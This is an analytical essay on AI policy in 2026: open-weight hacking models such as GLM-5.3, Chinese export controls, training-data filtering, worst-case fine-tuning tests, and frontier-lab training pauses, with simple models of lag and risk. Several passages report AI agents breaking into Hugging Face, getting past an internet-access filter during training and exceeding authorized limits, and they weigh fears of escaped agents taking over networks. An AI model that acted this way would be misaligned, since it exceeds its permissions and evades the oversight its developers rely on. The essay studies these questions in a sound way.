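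Glasswing followed this advice fairly closely and exposed the difficulty with it, which is that the buffer may end before everyone has adapted. The buffer's length depends on how quickly followers catch up, while the time needed to adapt depends on how quickly maintainers, hospitals and others can install fixes. Keeping a model private can lengthen the buffer somewhat, because rivals then can't distill it.

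Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would start strengthening defenses earlier. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) he argued for "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that make protection easier than attack. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software mathematically proven to work as intended. This resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin distrusts any plan that puts one authority in charge of everyone's safety. Glasswing fits only half of his program, because it strengthened defense but a single company decided who got the tool first. About 50 organizations had it in May.

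Buterin doesn't assume that defense will be ready in time. In a January 2025 follow-up, he suggested that governments might need the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two to buy time at a critical moment.

### Good systems against bad ones

The problem is harder when AI systems act by themselves. If somebody eventually builds a powerful one that escapes human control, could earlier and better-behaved systems contain it?

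Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, considered this in 2022 in *Nearcast-Based "Deployment Problem" Analysis*. He imagined a leading company that has built safe, very capable systems while others are close behind. The company could use them for defense, for example by finding and repairing the security holes that a dangerous system would exploit. It could also use them for deterrence, because a dangerous system, or a person who wants to misuse one, is less likely to attack if capable systems are likely to detect and stop the attempt. Karnofsky recognized that the company's own system might be dangerous if deployed too early, but that a less careful developer might deploy first if the company waited.

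Deterrence is less reliable against misuse because some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would cause a catastrophe even if the consequences for them were severe. Defense is the more reliable part of the plan because it doesn't depend on the attacker's motives.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was much less hopeful the same year. In *What Does It Take to Defend the World against Out-of-Control AGIs?*, he argued that a well-behaved system would have to obey laws, respect property and get people's permission, while an escaped one could ignore all of this. The well-behaved system's owners might also be reluctant to let it act freely enough to keep up with an attack. Being somewhat more capable may not make up for these limits.

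Glasswing is a mild example of what Byrnes had in mind. Anthropic could find flaws in 680 projects but couldn't repair other people's software without their cooperation. An attacker with GLM-5.3 doesn't need anyone's cooperation and can break into a stranger's computer to do damage, while a defender usually isn't allowed to break in even to install an update.

Governments can loosen some of these limits. In 2021 an American court allowed the FBI to remove hackers' software from hundreds of private email servers without telling the owners first. But the FBI didn't repair the flaw that had let the hackers in, so the owners still had to. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) proposed that organizations could also use AI to patch the software they run without waiting for its maker. Those with the staff to test such patches would fix flaws sooner,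 but many hospitals don't have that staff.

Byrnes's objection is strongest when an attacker needs to succeed only once and the defender needs everyone's cooperation. It is weaker when defenders can protect themselves separately, as a bank can by updating its own network.

### Software and biology

Software is a favorable case for defense by stronger AI because a program has a limited number of flaws, a repair closes each one permanently, and a company can copy the repair to millions of computers at almost no cost. Some software lacks these advantages. In a test by the security company Dragos, OpenAI's models found two unknown flaws in engineering software at a simulated power plant. A real plant can't restart its equipment to install a repair as easily as a person can restart a browser.

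In biology, most of the work of building a defense is physical. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The United States authorized the vaccine that December. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved two of the roughly 340 days, though AI might also shorten some of the testing. At the end of 2021, about four in ten people worldwide had not received any Covid-19 vaccine. Open-weight models take roughly six months to catch up, and six months after Moderna had its design, its large final trial had not begun.

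Defenders also can't search the human body for flaws and repair them in advance. They would have to predict which pathogen an attacker will choose from an enormous number of possibilities, and a list of the worst candidates would itself be dangerous. Stockpiled masks, better ventilation and ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the air are more promising because they work against many pathogens at once. Making this equipment and getting it into schools, offices and hospitals takes years, so a developer that waits until its model is dangerous to alert the people who would do this work is acting far too late.

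## GLM-5.3: how caution reaches followers

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights until August 28 because the model had become good at hacking faster than the company expected. Z.ai let selected security partners use the model first. In the autumn, other Chinese developers also became more careful, and China's government proposed banning the export of some AI tools that can attack important computer systems.

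Leaders' caution does more good if followers copy it. In the worked example at the beginning, halving every follower's yearly risk nearly halved the total risk, while removing the leader barely changed it.

### What Z.ai found

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which anyone had been able to download since June. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all of the improvement to post-training, the stage in which a model practices specific tasks after learning from text. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai added data and practice environments that rewarded the model for finding software flaws. The model got better at finding them, as intended, but it improved much more at exploiting them.

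| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (confirming flaws in source code) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 76.5% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (exploits built within six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 293 | 247 |

Z.ai ran its own tests of GLM-5.3. The model's lead on CyberGym is about ten of 1,507 tasks, which could easily be due to chance. It was well behind the American models on the two exploit tests. The model card lists Anthropic's model as Fable 5, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists it as Mythos 5. Mythos 5 seems more likely, since Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests to the public Fable.

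If two months of post-training could more than double GLM-5.2's exploit score, another developer with enough chips and practice environments might do the same with the copy it had already downloaded. Z.ai could not have prevented this by withholding GLM-5.3, even permanently.

### What two weeks achieved

Z.ai's plan resembled Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Z.ai gave partners early access, offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, and set up a public ledger of the flaws its models had found. The ledger listed 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, but only 53 of the flaws were public at launch, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3*. Z.ai kept the rest under embargo while it notified the projects.

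Two weeks was too short for most of the repairs, since even Firefox had typically taken longer to ship a finished fix. Z.ai also shortened its own delay in one respect by releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a version with 320 billion parameters instead of 753 billion, before those of the full model. The larger model's card includes no separate exploit scores for Flash, so the effect on attackers is hard to judge.

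The license for the full model does little to limit misuse. It requires a security review only for organizations that have yearly revenue above $10 billion and want to sell access to the model, according to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Hugging Face users downloaded GLM-5.3 about 410,000 times in one month.

Z.ai was more open about the danger than it had been with GLM-5.2, for which it reported no cyber results. But the model card doesn't report how often GLM-5.3 refuses harmful requests or how well its refusals withstand tampering. Z.ai said it had used the two weeks to test and harden the model, though outsiders can't tell from the card what changed. The safeguards later failed in most of Anthropic's tests.

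OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and the requirement doesn't expire after two weeks. OpenAI president Greg Brockman responded to GLM-5.3 on August 17 by warning that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier.

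### Closed weights and weaker attackers

By November, restraint had spread to three larger or better-known Chinese developers. The journalists Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, although Qwen had been among the world's most downloaded families of open-weight models. Tencent removed some cyber functions from Hy4 before release, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

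Alibaba's choice is the easiest to verify, because anyone can check whether the weights are available. Ding and Anderson give no figures for how much hacking ability Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro lost, and a user with the weights may be able to train some of it back. Still, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model on a general index in December, so Moonshot could weaken one dangerous skill without losing its market position.

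Their account mentions no comparable step by DeepSeek, whose models are popular with hackers and which Vapor Panda used in its espionage campaign.

### The export ban China proposed

On October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. Of the 23 that concern AI, the proposal would ban exports of six and require a license for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

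According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the main cyber ban would cover AI that generates malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if the technology meets specified thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defense or core government systems. AI that helps find vulnerabilities would need a license instead, presumably because defenders use it too.

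Exporters would also need a license for the weights and other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests. The table applies them to the two Chinese models that Western governments and companies worried about most that summer:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute | No | No |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | No | Yes |
| Among the world's ten best on a major ranking | Probably | Probably |

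ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP by October 20, and only four recent ones had 2 trillion parameters. The ranking test is the broadest and vaguest, because it doesn't specify who does the ranking and a model could meet it by ranking high for usage or training efficiency. A measure of size alone would have missed GLM-5.3, whose hacking skill came from practice.

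The proposed license requirement would still allow developers to release open weights. According to the ministry's questions and answers, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), open-sourcing an AI technology would qualify for an automatic license, which the ministry describes as almost immediate. Technology that is already public would be exempt, as would access through an app or a developer's own service, where the developer can at least monitor users. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect.

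Comments closed on November 15. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated December 3, still describes the catalogue changes as a proposal. However, one part has applied since October 16 and requires companies to register with the ministry before they export any of the listed technologies, even if the export had already begun.

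An export rule also can't do much about attackers inside China. Vapor Panda, a Chinese group, could obtain a Chinese model without any export.

### Why the followers changed

Z.ai says it delayed GLM-5.3 because its test results surprised it, which fits the dates. The delay came two months before the ministry published its draft, and the model was a large step beyond Kimi K3, released a month earlier. But two weeks would be an odd length for the delay if the test results were the only consideration, since the model was as good at hacking on August 28 as on August 14.

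Imitation explains the form of Z.ai's response better than its length. Vetted partners, a list of reported flaws and free scans for maintainers had all become familiar through Anthropic's work that spring. People can also bring norms with them when they change employers. Tencent's chief scientist, Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would reach a level at which "it's actually possible to do harm".

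Government pressure is the most likely reason for what happened later. In July the ministry had already asked companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign downloads of model weights, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Capacity's *China reportedly weighs up AI and chip export controls* (2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the October draft, which left little time to retrain the model in response. However, the ministry says it consulted leading companies before publishing the draft, so Moonshot may have known about it in advance.

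The government's motives went beyond safety. The July talks were about stopping the West from acquiring Chinese technology and start-ups, and ChinaTalk sorts the draft's provisions into those that protect intellectual property and those that protect state security. After Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, the authorities had the deal reversed. The October draft would let them block such a sale through export controls. A rule meant to keep valuable models in China may reduce misuse abroad, but the government could change it again once a different policy offers more commercial advantage.

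Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explained in August why the Chinese government had allowed open releases until then. It could have stopped them, so it must have considered the risk acceptable. Open models had won Chinese companies users and attention abroad and undercut expensive American services. Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would change the government's mind, since it already watches domestic internet users closely, but thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests might. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher, predicted in July that China might come to find models like Mythos too dangerous to release openly (quoted in Shen, 2026).

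Alibaba's commercial motives are hard to separate from its others. Customers can't run a closed Qwen on somebody else's servers, so they have to pay Alibaba to use it. The company also plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), and it would gain less from giving away models that few outsiders could afford to run. Z.ai had a commercial reason for its delay too, because saying that a model is too good at hacking to release at once advertises the model's abilities.

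Fear of liability probably mattered least. A victim would struggle to prove which downloaded model an attacker had used and that its developer was to blame. Companies in China have more to fear from their regulators than from a foreign lawsuit, and the ministry's registration rule gives regulators a record of who exported what.

Z.ai therefore seems to have delayed in response to its own tests, following the form the leaders had used. The later restrictions had more to do with the government, though Alibaba's business interests also favored them. Because the companies' reasons for restraint differ so much, some may abandon it sooner than others.

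### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Good intentions don't help much if a developer publishes weights and users can remove the safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the more durable method of keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

The researchers concentrated on biological weapons. They first used a list of technical terms to pick out documents that might be relevant, then used a small language model to select which of those to remove. Because the language model didn't have to process most of the text, filtering added less than 1% to the compute for training. They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, some with the filter and some without, and compared them.

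The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology but performed normally on unrelated tests. The researchers then attacked the filtering by training the models on up to 300 million tokens about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training far longer than models whose makers added safeguards only at the end. Refusals only hide information that is already in a model, so overcoming them takes less training than teaching a filtered model the subject.

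When the researchers put the relevant text into the prompt, the filtered models could use it, so an attacker with the right documents or a search tool could get around the filter. The models were also small, and a much larger one might infer some of the removed material from the ordinary biology left in its training data.

Filtering training data is less promising against hacking. A programmer who repairs a memory error needs to understand it much as an attacker does, so a filter strict enough to remove the attacker's knowledge would make a model worse at programming. GLM-5.3 also improved through practice on tasks with rewards, which filtering its training text would not have prevented. To limit cyber skills, a developer would also have to leave out that practice or train the model away from attacks afterwards. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and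 Anderson that removing attack material from training balances cost and effectiveness well but can't eliminate the risk.

### Testing the worst version

Before releasing a model, a developer can also estimate how dangerous malicious users could make it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025 after postponing them for more safety tests, and described the method in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

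OpenAI's researchers acted as a well-funded attacker would. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. It practiced difficult biology problems with a web browser, and it practiced hacking exercises. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" level of risk in both areas. It was slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but OpenAI judged the difference too small to advance what attackers could do, and then released gpt-oss.

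A worst-case test is a much better basis for publishing weights than a test of the safeguarded version that customers see, but it depends on how well the testers imitate future attackers. A worst-case test of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June would have had to anticipate the training that turned the same base model into GLM-5.3 by August. OpenAI has more chips and experience than most criminals, but methods improve, and people can try the new ones on weights that have already been published.

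Comparing each release with what is already public creates a second difficulty. Suppose every new open-weight model is allowed to be 5% more dangerous than the best existing one because the increase is marginal. After ten such releases, the danger has risen by 63% (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63), although no single developer made much difference. A fixed limit avoids this, but then a cautious developer may have to withhold a model that adds little to what others have published.

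Filtering and worst-case testing are both public techniques, so any follower can use them. Filtering requires few resources, but developers must do it before the main training run. Worst-case testing needs a skilled team, which a small developer may not have.

### Promises and rules

The developers that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised safety frameworks and agreed not to develop or deploy models whose severe risks they couldn't keep below their own thresholds. Twenty companies eventually signed, and METR found published policies from twelve in 2025. Z.ai still had no published policy in June 2026. The commitments carry no penalty, so a company that ignores them risks only its reputation.

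The Frontier Model Forum works mainly among the leading developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Followers outside the group can read the forum's published advice on testing, but they don't receive its confidential warnings. Those warnings would have been useful to a company surprised by its own model.

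European law has more force because it applies to any company that offers a model in the EU. The AI Act requires developers of models that pose "systemic" risk to assess and reduce that risk, including when the weights are open. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies that didn't sign must still follow the law, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations.

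The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but a capable model such as GLM-5.3 can stay near or below that threshold. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion parameters for each token. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, it would have to train on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Post-training adds to the total, but Z.ai hasn't said how much. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, so enforcement for such models depends on whether it chooses to.

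China has a domestic example of such rules. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. When the laboratory first reported test results in July 2025, no model had crossed its yellow line for cyberattacks. The framework is voluntary, but a Chinese company can adopt it without appearing to follow American or European instructions.

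U.S. policy has reached followers least. The White House's voluntary cyber reviews that summer left out open-weight models, including American ones, though Axios reported in August that the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate them.

### Is one holdout enough?

The objection to all these efforts is that they have to persuade everyone, since one published copy is enough to spread the capability, as it was with GPT-2. On this view, Alibaba's restraint achieves little while DeepSeek continues to publish.

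When fewer developers are willing to publish a capability, the first publication usually comes later. Suppose n developers are willing, and each reaches the capability at a random time during the year after the frontier does. The first will publish after an average of 12 / (n + 1) months. Defenders therefore have an average of two months with five such developers, four if three of the five become cautious, and six if only one remains willing.

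Followers also learn from one another. Other developers can't build on the weights of a closed Qwen model and will find it harder to distill, so Alibaba's decision may slow the holdouts too.

The calculation assumes that the remaining developers are no faster than those that dropped out. If the fastest one keeps publishing, persuading the rest to hold back adds no delay. Caution among Chinese companies could also send users and money to open-weight developers elsewhere, such as NVIDIA or Mistral. Caution can't delay the spread of skills that GLM-5.3 already has, because its weights have been public since August.

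## The pauses of 2026: whether restraint delays risk or moves it

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some of their most advanced training for safety reasons, although no agreement required their rivals to do the same. Just that February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. By December, the leaders of both companies were asking for limits on how fast everyone's models improve.

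A pause at the frontier may delay the first dangerous system, or it may let a less careful developer build that system first. It reduces the total risk only if somebody uses the time to make AI safer or society better defended.

### From a dropped pledge to a six-week delay

Until February, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The news site Semafor reported that under version 3.0, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did too, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches.

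OpenAI was the first to pause training, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On August 18, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Alberto credits the resignation with making safety fears mainstream in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to slow down. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. He also feared that within 6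 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compared studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he believed an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

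His plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the plan includes an exemption from antitrust law and four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

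The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the proposal within two days, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. President Trump refused to slow down, saying "Whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

On September 20, an OpenAI agent got past a filter on its internet access during training and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

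Anthropic also postponed the start of its next model's *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, from November to January. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if its security and alignment aren't good enough by January. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving over a hundred more.

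| Restraint | How long | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic held back Mythos | February to June | OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which completed one of the network attacks Mythos had |
| OpenAI paused some training | Two weeks in August, with one large run on hold until August 28 | Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights on August 28, and Anthropic paused its riskier training environments |
| OpenAI paused again and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | From late September, with no end date announced at the time | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 |
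| Anthropic delayed pretraining | November to January | Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and OpenAI brought out GPT-6 Cyber |

Rivals kept releasing models, but they had probably trained most of them before each pause began. Anthropic also kept releasing its own, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Its delay affects a model that the public wouldn't have seen until later.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The best evidence that something moved is that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October 26 prospectus, and a company risks legal trouble if it misleads investors. Anthropic also seems able to bear the delay. Amodei wrote in October that holding back Mythos had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", and the new delay is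 less than half as long as that one.

### How much time a pause buys

Suppose the leader stops just short of a danger threshold for D months. A follower is L months behind and moves at speed s, where 1 is its normal speed. The follower reaches the threshold after L/s months, so somebody crosses it after

min(D, L/s) months.

If the leader pauses for 18 months and the follower is six months behind:

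| Follower's speed | Follower arrives after | Delay | Who crosses first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 6 months | 6 months | Follower |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 12 months | Follower |
| 0.33 | 18 months | 18 months | Both together |
| 0 (stops too) | Not during the pause | 18 months | Leader |

If the follower is unaffected, two thirds of the leader's 18-month pause does nothing to delay the threshold. A pause shorter than L/s delays it by the pause's full length. If Anthropic's nearest rival were six months behind, a six-week delay would postpone the threshold by six weeks, and Anthropic would still cross it first.

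Most leading developers have several followers, and a pause by the leader delays the threshold only until the first follower reaches it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If an American rival is two months behind and doesn't slow down, an 18-month pause by one company delays the threshold by only two months, however far behind the Chinese developers are. A pause by all the American companies could therefore achieve far more than a pause by one.

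Even that might not be enough for Amodei, who wants an extra year or two. If Chinese developers are six months behind, s must be 0.5 to gain one year and 0.25 to gain two. If they are 12 months behind, gaining one year would not require them to slow down, but gaining two years would require s = 0.5.

Slowing down instead of stopping doesn't change how much progress the leader gives up before the follower catches up. If the leader works at half speed and the follower at full speed, a six-month lead lasts a year, but the leader still gives up six months of progress in that time.

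### Would the followers slow down too?

Chinese developers rely heavily on American chips and on what they learn from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. It estimates that they are six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. Besides distillation, they benefit from methods that American companies have already proven and from training data that costs much less a few months after it first goes on sale.

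These figures are the best available basis for estimating s. If a follower needs 6.5 months to reach the leader's present level with help and 13 months without it, s is 0.5. But the follower can still learn from every model released before the leader pauses, so its speed should stay near 1 at first and fall as it runs out of things to copy. It might also draw on other American companies that don't pause.

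The effect of a pause depends on what the leader stops doing. Suppose American companies keep training but hold each new model for six extra months before release. Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from each model, so the gap might not shrink and could even grow. The delay would give defenders more time before outsiders could misuse the models, but it would not reduce the risk of accidents inside a developer's own company, like the one in July.

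Limits on training slow the leader's own capability, so they reduce the lead more. ChinaTalk argues that they reduce it less than one might expect, because each further step in capability requires multiplying the compute. The formula used above for distillation gives a rough estimate. If American companies have 16 times China's compute and distillation is worth a factor of four, their lead is 6.5 months. Giving up half of their compute would reduce it to 13 × log(8/4) / log 16, or about 3.3 months, and giving up three quarters would eliminate it.

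*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because its lead in compute is more durable than its lead in models. Parrack estimates that the country has about nine times as much compute as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which he estimates makes its research 1.9 times as fast. By the same relation, if the American company used only twice its rival's compute for research, it would still work about 1.4 times as fast and could use the remaining 43% of its compute for safety, security or serving customers.

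He adds that pacing may not slow development much anyway, because haste has already set OpenAI back weeks or months through failed runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. His argument depends on export controls continuing to work and on whether China pools its companies' compute, an objection he considers. A theft of model weights would remove most of the lead overnight, whichever side had more chips, so improving security is a sensible use of a pause.

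### When a pause reduces the risk

The timing doesn't show whether anyone is safer. Suppose the leader's first system past the threshold has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the follower's has a 20% chance. Twelve months of safety work would cut the leader's risk to 2%. If the follower adopts the same methods before it crosses, its risk falls to 5%. As before, these numbers are invented and the failures are independent. The leader is six months ahead and pauses for 18 months in every row but the top one:

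| Situation | First crossing | Total chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | Now, by the leader | 28.0% |
| Leader pauses but changes nothing | Month 6, by the follower | 28.0% |
| Leader makes its own system safer | Month 6, by the follower | 21.6% |
| The same, but the follower moves at half speed and adopts the methods | Month 12, by the follower | 6.9% |
| Both pause but change nothing | Month 18, by the leader | 28.0% |
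| Both pause and use the new methods | Month 18, by the leader | 6.9% |

Even a joint pause only postpones a 28% risk if nobody uses the time. In this example, the leader's work on its own system helps somewhat, but most of the reduction in risk comes from slowing the follower so that safety methods are ready in time. At normal speed, the follower crosses the threshold after six months, before those methods exist, but at half speed it crosses just as they become available.

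The totals leave out two effects, one that could lower the risk and one that could raise it. If the leader crosses first with a safe system, it might use that system for defense. If it pauses and a careless rival overtakes it, the rival may also take its customers, researchers and influence over regulation.

### Is any lead large enough?

Amodei argues in his first essay that democracies can slow down by no more than US companies' lead over China, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. He says democracies should therefore also widen that lead through chip controls and action against distillation. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* had already argued that democracies must lead in AI.

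Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, replied in December that nobody says how large the lead has to be. People in Washington told her that stricter controls would put the United States far enough ahead to feel comfortable about pacing, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how far that was. She concludes from American policy that the implicit answer is that a larger lead is always better. The country would then never give up any of its lead for the sake of safety.

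She attributes this to anxiety more than to evidence. For a year, tests have consistently shown Chinese models to be months behind, but people keep finding other reasons to think China is about to win. One is electricity, since China generates about twice as much as the United States. But industry uses almost two thirds of it, and power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Another is that Chinese researchers are returning home, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

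Qian's conversations are weak evidence about what policymakers would accept, but policymakers' public statements fit her account. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", a standard that leaves no month for safety. 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, which is hard to reconcile with valuing every month of the lead.

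Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. If only a very large and lasting advantage is decisive, losing a few months of lead does much less harm than Sacks implied.

Anthropic's delay is a small counterexample to Qian's argument. The company gave up about six weeks of a 6-to-12-month lead, between an eighth and a quarter of it, without waiting for the lead to widen. But it chose the length of the delay itself, and under its February policy, as under American policy, someone still has to decide when a lead is significant enough to pause.

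### Yudkowsky and Grace

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives the bleakest answer. His two-year estimate corresponds to L = 24 and s = 1 in the formula. The lags measured in 2026 would give the leader even less time than he expected. His conclusion that restraint only postpones the deadline follows if nobody can use the delay to make AI safe. If Amodei is right that today's models offer "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into alignment, a year of delay is much more useful now than it was in 2022.

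Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, made the case for trying in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that December. She pointed out that societies have held back other technologies, including human cloning and geoengineering, without first setting up a world government. She also questioned whether developers are in an arms race. The winner of an ordinary arms race benefits, but if an unsafe AI would destroy whoever builds it, each developer has a reason to stop even if its rivals continue.

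Her reply applies best to companies and governments that believe the danger is real. A government that considers the fear a "hoax", as Trump called it, will still want to win the race. Cloning also promised much smaller profits than AI does. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work in 2026 without a treaty, though for weeks at a time rather than years.

Amodei now calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons include AI's benefits, his belief that companies can build it safely, and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. In that case the fear of being overtaken would no longer apply, and the disagreement would be about whether AI can be built safely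 at all.

### Agreeing on a speed limit

In his second essay, Amodei asks for laws that apply to every company at or near the frontier. The laws would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let authorities block training or release. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security research.

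Suppose, as an extreme case, that each model builds the next one and a generation takes 51 days, the recent average interval between leading developers' releases. Adding a 14-day wait to each cycle would stretch it to 65 days and slow progress by about 22%. A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 54% to 64%. In practice the slowdown would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with older models during the wait.

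OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on capability thresholds and cross each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI said that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that a company slowing down alone can't know whether others are doing the same. Amodei wants the matter decided by law, while OpenAI relies on an agreement between companies and doesn't say who would verify it.

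OpenAI would measure capability partly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. For N words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ)),

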